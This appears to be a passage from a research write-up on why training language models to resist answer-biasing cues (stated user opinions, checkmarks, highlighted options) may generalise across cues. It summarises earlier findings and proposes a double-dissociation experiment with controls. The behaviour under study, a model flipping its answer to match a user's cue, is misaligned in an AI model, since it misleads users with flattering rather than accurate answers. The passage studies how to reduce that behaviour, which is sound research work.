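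These results fit a model in which different cues enter separately but affect the answer through the same heads. If training mainly reduces what reaches those heads, it should protect against another cue only to the extent that the cue enters through the same early layers and positions. A single mechanism for all cues could also explain the results if training changed only the part that responds to cues before the question.

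Gautam and colleagues found that output matching changed activations in a different direction from the methods that match internal states. Gupta and colleagues found that all four methods weakened correct and wrong cues alike and left the circuit in use. Both findings can be true because different changes to the activations can reduce the input to the same heads.

### A test with drawn marks

A clean test would train one copy of a model on opinions and another on checkmarks, then test both copies on both cues. Without the second copy, the test could not reveal a double dissociation. The design would also need to meet several other conditions:

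- The checkmark should appear on a lone question, without worked examples.
- Training opinions should appear in several places, including beside an option.
- The two cues should have similar flip rates before training, and the experimenter should compare the drops in log-odds.
- A self-training control and a correction for letter preferences should accompany each result.
- The test should include correct marks and opinions, as well as questions whose answers are in a supplied passage. If accuracy on the passage questions fell too, the model would have learned to ignore its prompt.

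An experimenter could use the same design for marks in pictures by training a vision-language model to resist typed opinions and then testing it on highlighted options. The experimenter would have to report which parts of the model the training changed, because if it left the image encoder untouched, any protection against the highlight would have to come from the language model.

If training against either cue protected equally well against the other, without affecting answers to passage questions, that would be good evidence for a shared mechanism. If each trained copy of the model resisted only the cue it was trained against, even when both cues appeared in the same position, the two cues would probably enter the model separately. Patching both copies would then show whether the two pathways still converge before the model answers.
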